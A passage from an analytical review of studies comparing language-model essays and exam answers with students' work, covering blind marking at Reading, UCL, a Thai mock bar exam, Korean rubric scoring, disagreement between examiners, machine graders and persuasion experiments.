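- GPT-4 wrote it part by part and also had the rubric.
- o1 Preview, a newer OpenAI model built for reasoning, had the rubric and wrote part by part.

A marker who didn't know the source scored the reflections at 53%, 70%, 80% and 55%. The averages over the three written tasks were 57%, 66%, 72% and 61%. Better prompting raised GPT-4's average by about 15 points, enough to move a typical essay up by more than a full grade at many universities. Switching to the supposedly stronger model lowered the average by 11 points.

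These numbers should be treated with caution because there was only one essay for each combination of task and method. Wani and colleagues considered generating several from the same prompt, but found in a trial that markers would have recognised the outputs because they were so alike. Length may also account for part of the gain. The two highest-scoring reflections ran over the word limit, while the one that scored 55% kept to it.

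Marks also depend on the marker. The highest of the three student reflections got 70%, although the researchers had included one because its original mark was above 80%. That essay therefore dropped at least ten points when it was re-marked, about as much as the rubric changed GPT-4's mark. The prompt probably matters, since part-by-part prompting with the rubric beat the bare request on all three tasks, but the exact figures are not reliable.

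Prompts can also contain help that is easy to miss. Yeadon and colleagues say that they did no specific prompt engineering in the physics study, but they reworded the students' questions for GPT-4. Where the students had to say whether there is a satisfactory interpretation of quantum mechanics, the researchers used one prompt to request an essay on "the de Broglie/Bohm theory as an alternative to mainstream quantum mechanics interpretations". They took such suggestions from the module's syllabus. Choosing which theory to discuss is a good part of the work, and they had already done it for GPT-4. The rewording could also have lowered GPT-4's marks, because the markers judged how well each essay answered the original, broader question.

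Some studies prompt models to write below their best. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, a Korean study, prompted four models for essays at three school levels. That may be sensible for a comparison with schoolchildren, but a low score for an essay written at a younger pupil's level is weak evidence of how well the model can write.

The GRE scores indicate roughly how much picking the best output could add. GPT-4o got a 6 for 6.5% of its essays, so someone who generated ten would have at least one 6 about half the time. They would still have to recognise which essay a rater would score highest, and some of those 6s probably reflect a generous rater. Even so, a careful user could often get a 6 from GPT-4o although its average is 4.67.

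*Can I Do Better Than AI* (Hussaini, Astley and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods but compared just two essays. A third-year medical student in Manchester wrote a 3,000-word literature review on preventing breast cancer. A single prompt to ChatGPT-4o produced only 740 words, and a five-step prompt produced 1,117. A twelve-step prompt, which included the student's own essay plan, reached the full length and scored highest of the three, so the researchers compared that version with the student's. ChatGPT-4o marked the reviews, giving the student's 87% and the generated one 85%. The published section scores differ by a total of one mark out of 90. The student was also an author of the paper and had earned a distinction for an earlier review. A different student, topic or run of the same prompt could have reversed the order, and a single pair of essays is not enough to estimate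 how likely that is.

### Opinion questions and course questions

The topic may matter as much as the prompt, but its effect is harder to isolate because the studies also differ in many other ways.

| Study | Students | Topics | Prompt | Model | Markers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GRE test-takers, from official averages | Two general opinion questions | Exam wording and a word count | Ten models, up to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | GRE raters, fully blind | Nine of ten models above the test-takers' 3.44 |
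| Ibrahim and colleagues | Undergraduates in Abu Dhabi | Ten questions from each of 32 courses | Question pasted unchanged | ChatGPT, January 2023 | Three graders per course, unaware of machine text | Model level or ahead on 9 courses |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Durham physics students | History and philosophy of physics | Reworded questions with hints from the syllabus | GPT-4 | Five module markers, blind | Students 66.9, model 65.7 |
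| Revell and colleagues | Oxford first-years | Seven passages of Old English poetry | Varied task wording, eight outputs discarded | GPT-4 | Oxford markers, partly blind | Students 63.6, model 60.5 |
| TaxProf Blog | Maryland law students | Eight final exams | The exam, with reasoning effort set to "xhigh" | GPT-5.5 | Law professors, blinding not stated | B+ to A+ on the students' curve |
| Wani and colleagues | Three past students per task | Three written tasks in digital health | Four methods | GPT-4 and o1 Preview | Academic staff, blind | Model 53–80, top students 70–82 |

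The models of 2023 and 2024 clearly outscored students only on general opinion questions, in Passau and on the GRE. We would expect this if having to use taught material was what held the models back on other essays.

But the students changed along with the topics. GPT-4 outscored anonymous forum writers on opinion questions and did slightly worse than Oxford undergraduates on Old English poetry. We can't tell whether the topic or the students made the difference. To find out, researchers would need to have the same students write both kinds of essay and the same markers score them against a model's, which none of these studies did. The GRE result also comes from only two topics, however many essays each model wrote on them.

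The study in Abu Dhabi comes closest, since it included different kinds of question from the same courses. Ibrahim and colleagues had the lecturers classify every question by the kind of knowledge and thinking it required. A little surprisingly, ChatGPT outscored the students only on questions that called for factual knowledge. It did worst, relative to the students, on mathematics and trick questions. So the need for facts doesn't by itself make a course question hard for a model, and even the model of January 2023 had plenty of facts.

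A model may lack the particular material that a course assumes. The clearest case is o3's worst law exam, which was in administrative law. *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision from 1984, had required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Court overruled it after o3's training data ended, and according to TaxProf Blog, the professors blame this for the low grade. Students who attended the classes presumably knew about the change. A sentence in the prompt would have given o3 the same information, so its disadvantage came from the prompt as much as from the topic.

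The reflective task at La Trobe asked students to discuss their own work placement. ChatGPT received only the instructions and, in some versions, the rubric, so any placement experience in its essays was invented. One of those essays still earned 80%, ten points more than the best student's, from a marker who could not check whether the placement had happened.

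## Machine answers in real and mock examinations

Many markers in the rating studies knew they were taking part in research, and some knew it was about ChatGPT. A few research groups have avoided this by secretly mixing generated answers into a set of exam scripts, so that examiners believe every script comes from a candidate.

This is the strongest form of blinding because it hides the experiment as well as the source of each answer. Examiners who don't know about a comparison can't try to help one side. A few generated scripts in a large pile are unlikely to stand out through repetition, as they may have for the GRE raters. They also won't become the examiners' idea of a normal answer, as could have happened in Passau.

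Secret submission also lets the same people mark the model's and the students' scripts in the same weeks with the same rubric, so researchers don't have to compare the model's marks with an official average from a different procedure. In a real exam, examiners also have their usual reasons to be careful, because the marks count.

It can't stop examiners from suspecting particular scripts, though. Since ChatGPT's release, anyone who marks unsupervised work may wonder whether a student used it, whether or not an experiment is going on.

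*Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) describes an early blind test in which graders at the University of Minnesota Law School gave GPT-3.5's exam answers an average of about C+, a pass but below the student mean. The model's essays were coherent and well structured but often missed key issues in the question.

### Fictitious students at Reading

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested GPT-4 in the psychology department's exams at the University of Reading in England. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024) describes how the university set up accounts for 33 fictitious students. The researchers used these accounts to hand in 63 generated submissions in five modules, alongside 1,134 from real students.

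All five exams were take-home. In three modules, students had two and a half hours to answer four short questions in up to 200 words each. In the other two, they had eight hours to write one 1,500-word essay, choosing from three or four questions. Students could use their notes, academic papers and the internet, but the university prohibited AI.

The prompt was a single sentence that gave the exam question and a word count, and asked for references to academic literature in the text but no separate list. GPT-4's short answers tended to be too long and its essays too short, so the researchers requested 160 words for short answers and 2,000 for essays. If an essay was still well short, they typed "Please continue your response" and joined the pieces without editing them. When several fictitious students needed answers to the same question, the researchers pressed "regenerate" for each new version.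 They discarded nothing, unlike Revell and colleagues in the Oxford poetry study.

The researchers did help GPT-4 with one essay, which asked students to find a well-designed object and explain what was good about it. They picked a revolving door with push plates, supplied the picture and asked GPT-4 to explain why it was well designed.

Academic staff and trained PhD students marked the anonymous scripts. Where a module had several markers, they first graded a few scripts together and settled their differences. A moderator later checked the marking for consistency by reading a random sample, along with any script that had failed or that a marker had flagged. The moderator didn't give a second mark, so a typical grade depended on one person's judgement.

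None of the markers knew about the study until the researchers explained it to them afterwards, but nearly all had been aware that students might use AI. The department had told them to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true", and some had run exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts.

Markers flagged four of the 63 AI-generated submissions for possible misconduct or poor academic practice, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. All four submissions consisted of short answers.

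| Module | Format | Student submissions | Generated submissions | Flagged | How often the generated group won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | Nearly 100% |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | Nearly 100% |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
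| Final year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | 19% |

The generated submissions scored, on average, just over half a degree classification higher than the students' work. A British classification, such as an upper second, usually covers ten percentage points, so the lead was a little more than five points. In one first-year module, the lead was close to a full classification. Only 16% of student submissions scored above the median generated submission in the same module.

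### What the 83.4% figure measures

The last column of the table comes from resampling, which also produced the study's most prominent number. Scarfe and colleagues report an 83.4% chance that the generated submissions would outperform an equal number of randomly chosen student submissions. This figure compares groups of submissions, so it does not mean that a generated essay would beat a student's essay 83 times in 100.

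In a module with 16 generated submissions, the researchers compared the median grade of those 16 with the median grade of 16 student submissions drawn at random. They repeated the draw 100,000 times and recorded the percentage of draws in which GPT-4's median was higher.

Comparing group medians can turn a moderate advantage into a near-certain win. Suppose that 30% of the students in a module do at least as well as the median generated submission. The median of a random group of 15 students would match or beat that submission only if at least eight of them came from that 30%, which happens about 5% of the time. GPT-4 would therefore win 95% of such comparisons. If 40% of the students did that well, it would still win 79%.

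So "nearly 100%" in four modules means that GPT-4's typical grade was reliably higher than the typical student's, not that nearly every generated submission beat nearly every student. The 16% figure is more informative about individuals, although it leaves out students who tied with the median generated submission. Ties were probably common, because the marking scale for each question had only three upper-second marks (62, 65 and 68).

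The overall figure of 83.4% is also far from the result for any single module, because it averages four modules at about 99.5% with the final-year module at 19%. The five modules are weighted equally, so the final-year module counts for a fifth of the average despite having only three of the 63 generated submissions. Weighting the modules by their number of generated submissions would give an average of about 96%.

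The three generated final-year essays did poorly against the students' essays. Their win rate of 19%, calculated for groups of three, implies that only about 12 of the 42 students scored below the middle generated essay.

The researchers left the four flagged submissions out of their grade plots. This could hardly have changed the results, because the markers flagged none of the essays, and removing one or two submissions from a group of 14 or 16 rarely moves the median far. Any change could have made GPT-4's grades look better if a marker had flagged an answer for invented references and also given it a low grade. The omission matters more to a student considering cheating, since a flagged script could lead to a misconduct case whatever its grade.

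### Short answers and essays

The Reading result differs from those of the rating studies, in which GPT-4 did about as well as undergraduates on course material, or slightly worse. One likely reason is that only 17 of the 63 Reading submissions were essays, and the other 46 were sets of short answers. A 200-word answer leaves little room to develop an argument, and a student with four to write in two and a half hours has little time to polish them. The Durham physics students also wrote short answers, but they had much longer to write them.

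The second-year essay module provides the best evidence here about longer writing. GPT-4's 14 essays had a higher median mark than almost any random group of 14 student essays, and the markers read them alongside 250 real essays, which is a stronger design than most of the rating studies had. But the 14 essays answered at most four questions, and several were new versions of an answer to the same question. If one question happened to suit GPT-4, three or four essays would have benefited at once.

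The final-year essays showed the opposite result. Scarfe and colleagues note that this is consistent with GPT-4 struggling with more abstract reasoning, but they are rightly wary of concluding much from three essays in one module. Final-year students may also write better than second-years, or the questions may have depended more on what the lecturer had taught.

### Students who may have used AI

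Because the Reading exams were taken at home, a language model may have written some of the 1,134 student submissions, partly or wholly. Scarfe and colleagues couldn't estimate how many, but they thought it very likely that their markers had graded such work without noticing. This problem didn't arise with the Passau student essays, which were written before ChatGPT was released.

It isn't obvious which way students' use of GPT-4 would bias the comparison. If students submitted its answers unchanged, their marks would move towards its marks, and the measured gap would understate GPT-4's lead over unaided students. Students who corrected its mistakes might have scored higher than GPT-4 alone, which would also hide part of the gap. But the researchers suggest that some students may have edited GPT-4's answers and made them worse. The size of GPT-4's lead is some evidence that most students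 didn't submit its answers unchanged.

A more recent case at Brown University in the United States shows how unreliable unsupervised scores can be. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses the marks of 59 students who took an unsupervised midterm and then a supervised final exam. Students who do well on one exam usually do well on the next, but here the correlation was 0.06, so midterm scores barely predicted final scores. The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission. The paper treats AI use as only one possible explanation for the weak correlation.

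Researchers at University College London avoided this problem by using supervised, closed-book exams, in which students had little opportunity to consult a chatbot. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) modelled their study on the Reading one and covered all eight first-year mathematics exams. They collected five answers from ChatGPT-4o to each of the 33 questions, copied them by hand into 40 exam scripts and added these to the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware that any scripts contained AI answers. The comparison included 128 students.

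ChatGPT-4o averaged 71.1 and the students averaged 69.1, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The model's combined marks varied far less, with a standard deviation of 1.5 compared with 15.1 for the students, largely because Walker and colleagues combined separate answers to different questions. Good and bad answers tended to cancel out, whereas a student who is weak in one exam is usually weak in others.

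These exams contain no essays, but they help show how far a result from one or two modules can be trusted. ChatGPT-4o outscored the students in five modules and scored lower in three. It scored 22.5 points more than the students in multivariable calculus and 13 points less in integration, where it relied on results that undergraduates normally learn in their third year. Testing only one of those two modules could have shown a large lead for either ChatGPT-4o or the students, depending on the module chosen. The evidence on essays from Reading comes from only two modules.

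### The Thai bar examination

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock bar exam held in Thailand in early 2026 that required long written answers. The researchers recruited 42 law students and legal practitioners who were preparing for the bar, Thailand's qualifying exam for legal practice, to sit the mock exam under supervision. They also secretly entered eight language models under ordinary candidate numbers.

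Each candidate answered three questions on partnership and company law, whereas the real exam has four sessions of ten questions each. Three qualified examiners wrote the questions and the official answers before anyone sat the mock exam, so these could not have been in any model's training data. The law is public and presumably was.

The human candidates had three hours and wrote by hand, under supervision and without electronic aids. The models had no search or other tools. The researchers prompted them to write flowing legal prose in Thai, in the style of a student's handwritten answer, and each model answered each question once. The researchers had the models' answers copied into the same kind of booklet the students used, and shuffled all the booklets together. They didn't tell the examiners that any participant was a machine.

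For each question, one examiner marked all 50 answers from 0 to 10. The conventional pass mark for three questions is 15 out of 30. The entrants included the then-leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, four Chinese models, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
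| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| **Average of the 8 models** | **3.00** | **5.25** | **4.88** | **13.12** |
| **Average of the 42 people** | **3.86** | **4.45** | **3.73** | **12.04** |

On average, the models scored about one point higher than the humans. Given how widely the scores varied, this is an effect size of only about 0.2, and with eight models the difference could easily be due to chance.

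The average of the eight models isn't very meaningful because it depends on which models the researchers entered. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 18.7, well above the human average. The other five averaged 9.8, and none of them reached the human average. A different selection of models could have given either the models or the humans a large lead.

The best human candidate scored 21, one point more than the two best models, Claude and Gemini. If "outperform" refers to the best single script, people did better, though there were 42 candidates and only eight models. A typical candidate scored far below Claude and Gemini.

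In the table published by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, three of the eight models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro) have totals of at least 15. That is a pass rate of 37.5%, practically the same as the human rate of 36% (15 of 42 people). But they mistakenly write that only two models passed, or 25%, and add that one could describe this as the models doing worse than the human candidates. They also write that five models scored at or below the human median of 11.5, when the table shows four.

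### The grilled-chicken question

The models' small lead came from questions 2 and 3. On question 1 the human candidates were ahead, by 0.86 of a point.

In that question, three friends run a partnership that sells grilled chicken. One of them orders fresh chicken for 100,000 baht despite the objections of the other two, who refuse to accept it when it arrives. Candidates had to work out whom the supplier could hold liable. The supplier can demand the money from all three, because one section of the Thai civil code makes all partners liable for anything that one of them does in the ordinary course of the business. Another section says that a partner may not make a contract if another partner has objected, but that rule only governs the partners' dealings with each other.

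According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, models that cited only one side of this distinction lost most of their marks. Under the official marking scale, an answer with the wrong conclusion can score at most 4, even if its reasoning is good, and an answer with the right conclusion but unusable reasoning can score at most 1. Qwen and GLM-5 both scored 0, a mark given only for unusable reasoning.

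The researchers suggest that questions 2 and 3 favoured the models because they rewarded more mechanical matching of legal rules to facts. This is possible, but the explanation may owe something to hindsight. Question 2 also depended on an exception to a general rule. The exception protects outsiders who deal in good faith with a company's former directors. Gemini got its highest mark on question 1, so the distinction wasn't too hard for every language model.

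The examiner could also be part of the explanation. Each question had a different examiner, and the three disagreed sharply about some of the answers that they all marked, so we can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the examiner.

The individual totals are unreliable too, because each is the sum of only three marks and the model answered each question only once. GPT-5.4 Pro passed by one point. Human error can also distort a single grade, as happened with one disappointing result for OpenAI's o3 at the University of Maryland, according to TaxProf Blog. A researcher who collected ten answers from each model to each question could tell whether a low mark reflected a weak model or chance variation in its answers.

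### Problem questions with a correct answer

The Thai answers are essays in the sense that candidates had to write out their reasoning at length. But whether the supplier can recover the money from all three partners has one right answer, and the examiners had an official answer to check against. A student writing an argumentative essay on cooperation and competition can defend either side and still get full marks.

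This makes the Thai exam a tougher test of content than the Passau study, whose scales had no criterion for factual accuracy. A fluent essay that reaches the wrong conclusion can't get half marks, so when Claude scores 20, good prose alone can't explain it. The exam is less informative about skills that matter more in an argumentative essay, such as choosing a position, finding examples and persuading a reader who disagrees.

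An exam in Poland shows that the form and legal content of an answer can differ widely in quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes about public contracts. The models could use a database of laws and past rulings. In the written part, they had to draft a judgment on a set of facts.

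The official jury gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to the Polish model Bielik. The pass mark was 50. GPT-4.1 earned 18 of the 20 points for the structure of the judgment, but none of the three models earned any of the 30 points for their use of legal provisions.

The Polish marking was much less well protected against bias. The research group attempted the exam after the real candidates had finished, and livestreamed the attempt to staff at the two institutions involved. A jury that expects machine errors may look harder for them. But some errors were clearly factual, such as Claude's judgment naming one adjudicator where the case required three. The standard was also higher than in Thailand, because applicants to the Chamber must already be qualified lawyers with at least five years of relevant experience. The models in the Thai exam were also newer, so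 the two results don't contradict each other.

### What the Reading and Thai designs settle

The Reading study shows that in 2023 someone could paste a psychology exam question into GPT-4, submit the answer through the university's normal system, and usually get a better grade than most students without a marker flagging it. This holds whether or not the other students were honest, because an exam grade is relative to the other submissions. The result also comes from real marking, with more than a thousand student submissions.

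The same study is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 wrote better than students could by themselves. To show that, we would need to know that the students had worked alone, and would want more essays on more questions.

The Thai exam is better suited to that comparison. Supervision kept the human candidates from using AI, the questions were new, and neither they nor the models could look anything up. However, the models didn't face the time pressure of a handwritten exam. The candidates were paid to take part, but passing the mock exam didn't qualify them for anything, so some may have prepared less than they would for the real bar exam.

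The Thai study shows that the strongest models of early 2026 could get marks close to the best candidate's from examiners who thought people had written the answers. Three questions are too few to rank the models reliably or to establish a general advantage over people. The sample is also already dated, because by the time the researchers published their results in June, they were using the newer Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro in another part of the study but had not tested them on the exam.

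## What the marks measure: rubrics, disagreement between markers and persuasion

The Thai Bar Council's rules cap the mark for a wrong conclusion at 4 out of 10, however good the prose. A different cap would have changed the scores of both people and models. Rubrics for argumentative essays contain many such choices, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much each one affected it.

### Where an 18-point gap came from

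In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Shinwoo Park and Yo-Sub Han of Yonsei University broke down the scores of 30 Korean argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays, and four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) wrote six each. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored all 30 on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

The students averaged 53.44 and the models 71.79, a gap of 18.35 points. Every model had a higher average than the students. The last column below is calculated from unrounded averages, so it can differ by 0.01 from the result you would get using the rounded ones.

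| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the topic | 5 | 3.67 | 4.97 | +1.31 |
| Consistent position | 5 | 3.56 | 4.72 | +1.17 |
| Relevant evidence | 5 | 3.44 | 4.83 | +1.39 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Depth of evidence | 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Counterargument | 5 | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
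| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Links between sentences | 5 | 3.33 | 4.50 | +1.17 |
| Accurate vocabulary | 5 | 4.67 | 4.97 | +0.31 |
| No needless repetition | 5 | 4.22 | 4.17 | −0.06 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
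| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |

Spelling and register (whether the language is formal enough for an essay) contribute 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. That percentage slightly overstates their importance, because the gap is the 23.4 points the models gained on twelve criteria minus the 5.0 they lost on four. Spelling and register make up 35% of those 23.4 points.

The scoring scale for spelling is steep. An essay with errors in less than 1% of its words gets all 10 points, one with 1% to 3% gets 5, and one with 3% or more gets none. A 500-word essay with four errors therefore gets full marks, while one with fifteen gets zero. Register is scored either 5 or 0. Every reader gave the generated essays full marks for spelling, and the essays got full marks for register in 70 of 72 ratings, so these criteria hardly distinguish a good generated essay from a poor one.

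Correct language explains only part of the models' lead. Without those two criteria, they would still be ahead by about 10 points out of 85. They scored roughly twice as high as the students for the sufficiency and depth of their evidence, and nearly twice as high for dealing with counterarguments. As in Passau, no criterion covers whether the evidence is true.

The students did better on creative content and on natural phrasing, meaning Korean that doesn't sound like a translation. They tied with Qwen2, the best of the models, on creative wording, where all the scores were very low.

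A different panel could easily have written a different rubric. The readers started from a framework by the National Institute of Korean Language, which gives 10 of its 45 points to expression. They raised this to 50 out of 100 and added the two creativity criteria, worth 20 points. Before making these changes, they had guessed the source of each essay in an earlier batch, learned the answers and discussed what the generated essays had in common. This may have steered them towards the criteria on which student and generated essays differ most, some favouring the students and others the generated essays. Park and Han say that nobody has validated the rubric as a measure of writing.

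### Changing the weights

A school that cares more about originality than correctness could drop spelling and register and give their 15 points to creative content, creative wording and natural phrasing. Those three criteria would then be worth 40 points in total instead of 25, and the other eleven would still be worth 60.

The students earned 9.72 of the original 25 points, which becomes 9.72 × 40/25 = 15.6. Adding the 37.1 points they earned on the other eleven criteria gives a new total of about 52.6. The same calculation for each model gives:

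| Source | Original total | Reweighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 75.9 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 69.4 | 57.8 |
| Solar | 67.7 | 54.5 |
| Students | 53.4 | 52.6 |

The students are still last, but the average gap has fallen from 18 points to 7. Solar's lead has fallen from 14 points to about 2, which is very small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 12 in the students' totals. The students would match the average model only if the three criteria carried about 56% of the marks, which few teachers would accept.

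When Park and Han gave all 16 criteria equal weight, the models' average lead grew to about 21 points, partly because creativity then counted for less. Giving content, organisation and expression a third of the weight each increased it to about 23, because the models were furthest ahead on organisation, which originally carried only 10 points. The models stayed ahead under each set of weights, but their lead ranged from 7 to 23 points.

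The reweighting in the students' favour also relies on the scores the readers agreed on least. For the average of three readers, the intraclass correlation is 0.82 for the total, but only 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative wording and 0.23 for natural phrasing. On natural phrasing, one reader rated every model's Korean above the students'. Another gave the students 4.17 out of 5 and GPT-4o zero for all six of its essays, while the third gave both full marks.

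Readers judged creative content yes or no, with a yes worth ten points. The students got a yes in 8 of 18 ratings and Qwen2 in 5 of 18, so one changed answer would move either average by more than half a point. The readers were also guessing the source of each essay as they scored it, and might have been reluctant to call an essay creative once they had decided that a machine wrote it.

This is weak evidence that the students were more creative, but it suggests a problem for rubric design. Markers can easily count errors but struggle to agree on creativity, so a rubric made up of criteria they can apply consistently will tend to favour whoever makes the fewest errors.

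### School levels

The 18-point gap is an average over three very different groups of students. The researchers prompted the models to write at elementary, middle or high-school level, and the readers used the same rubric throughout.

| School level | Students | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 42.50 | 67.25 | 24.75 |
| Middle | 53.83 | 75.50 | 21.67 |
| High | 64.00 | 72.63 | 8.63 |

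The students' scores rise by more than 20 points between elementary and high school, while the models' scores rise and then fall slightly. When the models were instructed to write like elementary pupils, their essays still scored higher than those by actual high-school students. Qwen2 scored higher at elementary level (77) than at high-school level (71).

So the overall gap is partly due to the inclusion of young children, and it would have been less than half as large with only high-school students. There were only two student essays at each level, so one unusually good or bad essay could change the pattern. The trend is therefore weak evidence that undergraduates would catch up, although that would fit the close results at Durham and Oxford.

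Six student essays are also too few to estimate how Korean students write in general, and a different six students might have produced a much smaller gap. Within this sample, the models' lead is fairly secure. It remains if any one student essay and any one generated essay are left out, and the generated essay scored higher in 136 of the 144 possible pairings with a student essay.

### Three examiners, one answer

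The Korean readers also disagreed about how far ahead the models were. One put them 25 points ahead on average, and the other two about 15.

Such disagreement is common when experts judge writing. In a 2007 study of essays by learners of English, which Park and Han cite, Khaled Barkaoui found that raters accounted for the largest share of the variability. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recount a 2014 experiment in which the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A repeat in 2021, with five times as many papers, had much the same result.

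The Thai bar study is unusual because it traced a disagreement to its cause. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had all three examiners independently mark all 15 answers from five of the mock exam's candidates, one of whom was Claude 4.6 Opus. The examiners worked from the same question, official answer and marking rules, but hadn't practised marking together.

Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the markers, was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.71. Nearly all the disagreement came from three answers to question 2, which was about a company's debts to outsiders after a change of directors.

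In one of these answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion on both parts of the question and discussed the outsiders' good faith, but never cited the section of the civil code that protects people who act in good faith. Examiner A gave the answer 1 out of 10, Examiner B 7 and Examiner C 8.

All three examiners could defend their marks under the rules. An answer with the right conclusion gets 0 or 1 if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. The rules don't cover sensible reasoning that leaves out the decisive section. Examiner A treated the omission as fatal, and the other two treated it as a minor fault. The two other disputed answers had the same omission. One received 1, 7 and 7, and the other received 2, 6 and 6.5. Without these three answers, agreement rises to 0.73.

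This matters for comparing people and models because each question in the mock exam had only one examiner. If Examiner A had marked question 2 instead of Examiner B, anyone who left out that section would probably have lost about five or six points, in an exam with a pass mark of 15. GPT-5.4 Pro got 7 on the question and passed by one point, so it would have failed under Examiner A if its answer had left out the section.

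The models did worst on question 1, about the chicken supplier, which Examiner A marked. Examiner A's strictness seems unlikely to explain the low marks, because the examiners agreed closely on the five answers to that question that they all marked, with an alpha of 0.78.

### Machine graders on the disputed answers

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 language models grade the 15 answers, using the same materials as the examiners. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the models averaged at least 5, close to the marks of Examiners B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, came near Examiner A, and its marks were erratic, at 1, 5.5 and 0.5.

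The claim that the 22 models adopted the majority view is slightly exaggerated. The three models that the researchers studied most closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) gave 5.5 or 6 to the answer that received 1, 7 and 8 from the examiners. They classed its reasoning as "acceptable", a category that none of the examiners had used. If siding with the majority means giving an average mark of at least 6, the lowest mark that either B or C gave, 18 of the 26 models did so. Still, none of the models consistently took Examiner A's view.

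Those three models had an alpha of 0.77 across the 15 answers, about twice the examiners' figure. But on questions 1 and 3 taken together, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. The models agreed more overall because they took a similar view of an issue that the rules leave open. This doesn't show that their view is correct or that machine grading is more reliable than expert grading. The "majority" here is only two people, and another panel of three might have split the other way.

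A researcher who chooses a machine grader because it agrees with the average human mark will tend to select one that shares the majority's view. Such a grader would give every answer with a missing section a respectable mark, which would hide the fact that someone like Examiner A would mark those answers very differently.

Agreement between models can also have trivial causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8 because their conclusions were right, even though it had noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete.

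When the researchers withheld the official answer, agreement between the three leading models fell from 0.77 to 0.47. This is the most relevant test for argumentative essays, because a question such as whether schools should teach competition or cooperation has no official answer. Machine graders may therefore agree less about an essay on that question than they did about Thai company law.

### Do better marks mean a more persuasive essay?

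Arguments are usually meant to change the minds of people who don't already agree. A better rubric or closer agreement between markers wouldn't show whether an essay does this. Researchers can test it directly, without a rubric or anyone judging the writing, by asking people for their opinion before and after they read the essay.

Asking people which argument seems more persuasive is not a good substitute. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers who compared pairs of debaters agreed little with one another (alpha = 0.19).

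*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured both the impression a text made and its effect on opinion. In the experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. A model then wrote a paragraph for each of them, based on an opinion rating, bullet points or the person's own paragraph. The writers could edit the model's version but did so only 23% of the time. Readers who didn't know AI was involved rated the model's paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, on scales from 0 to 100.

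The researchers then showed 800 of the paragraphs to 7,996 new readers. The model's paragraphs shifted opinion by 1.41 points more than the human ones, again on a 100-point scale. This effect is real but tiny compared with the difference in how informative the paragraphs seemed.

The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the 800 paragraphs were not a random sample. Half came from the pairs in which readers had perceived the human and model versions most differently, and half from the pairs they had perceived as most alike. The model had no significant advantage in persuasion in the most similar pairs, and an advantage of 2.87 points in the most different ones. So texts that make a better impression do seem to persuade more, but only slightly, even when the difference in impression is large.

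How persuasive a model's writing seems also depends on the writing it is compared with. Röttger and colleagues found that a model's help changed readers' impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the extra persuasion may come largely from cases where the model replaced poor writing.

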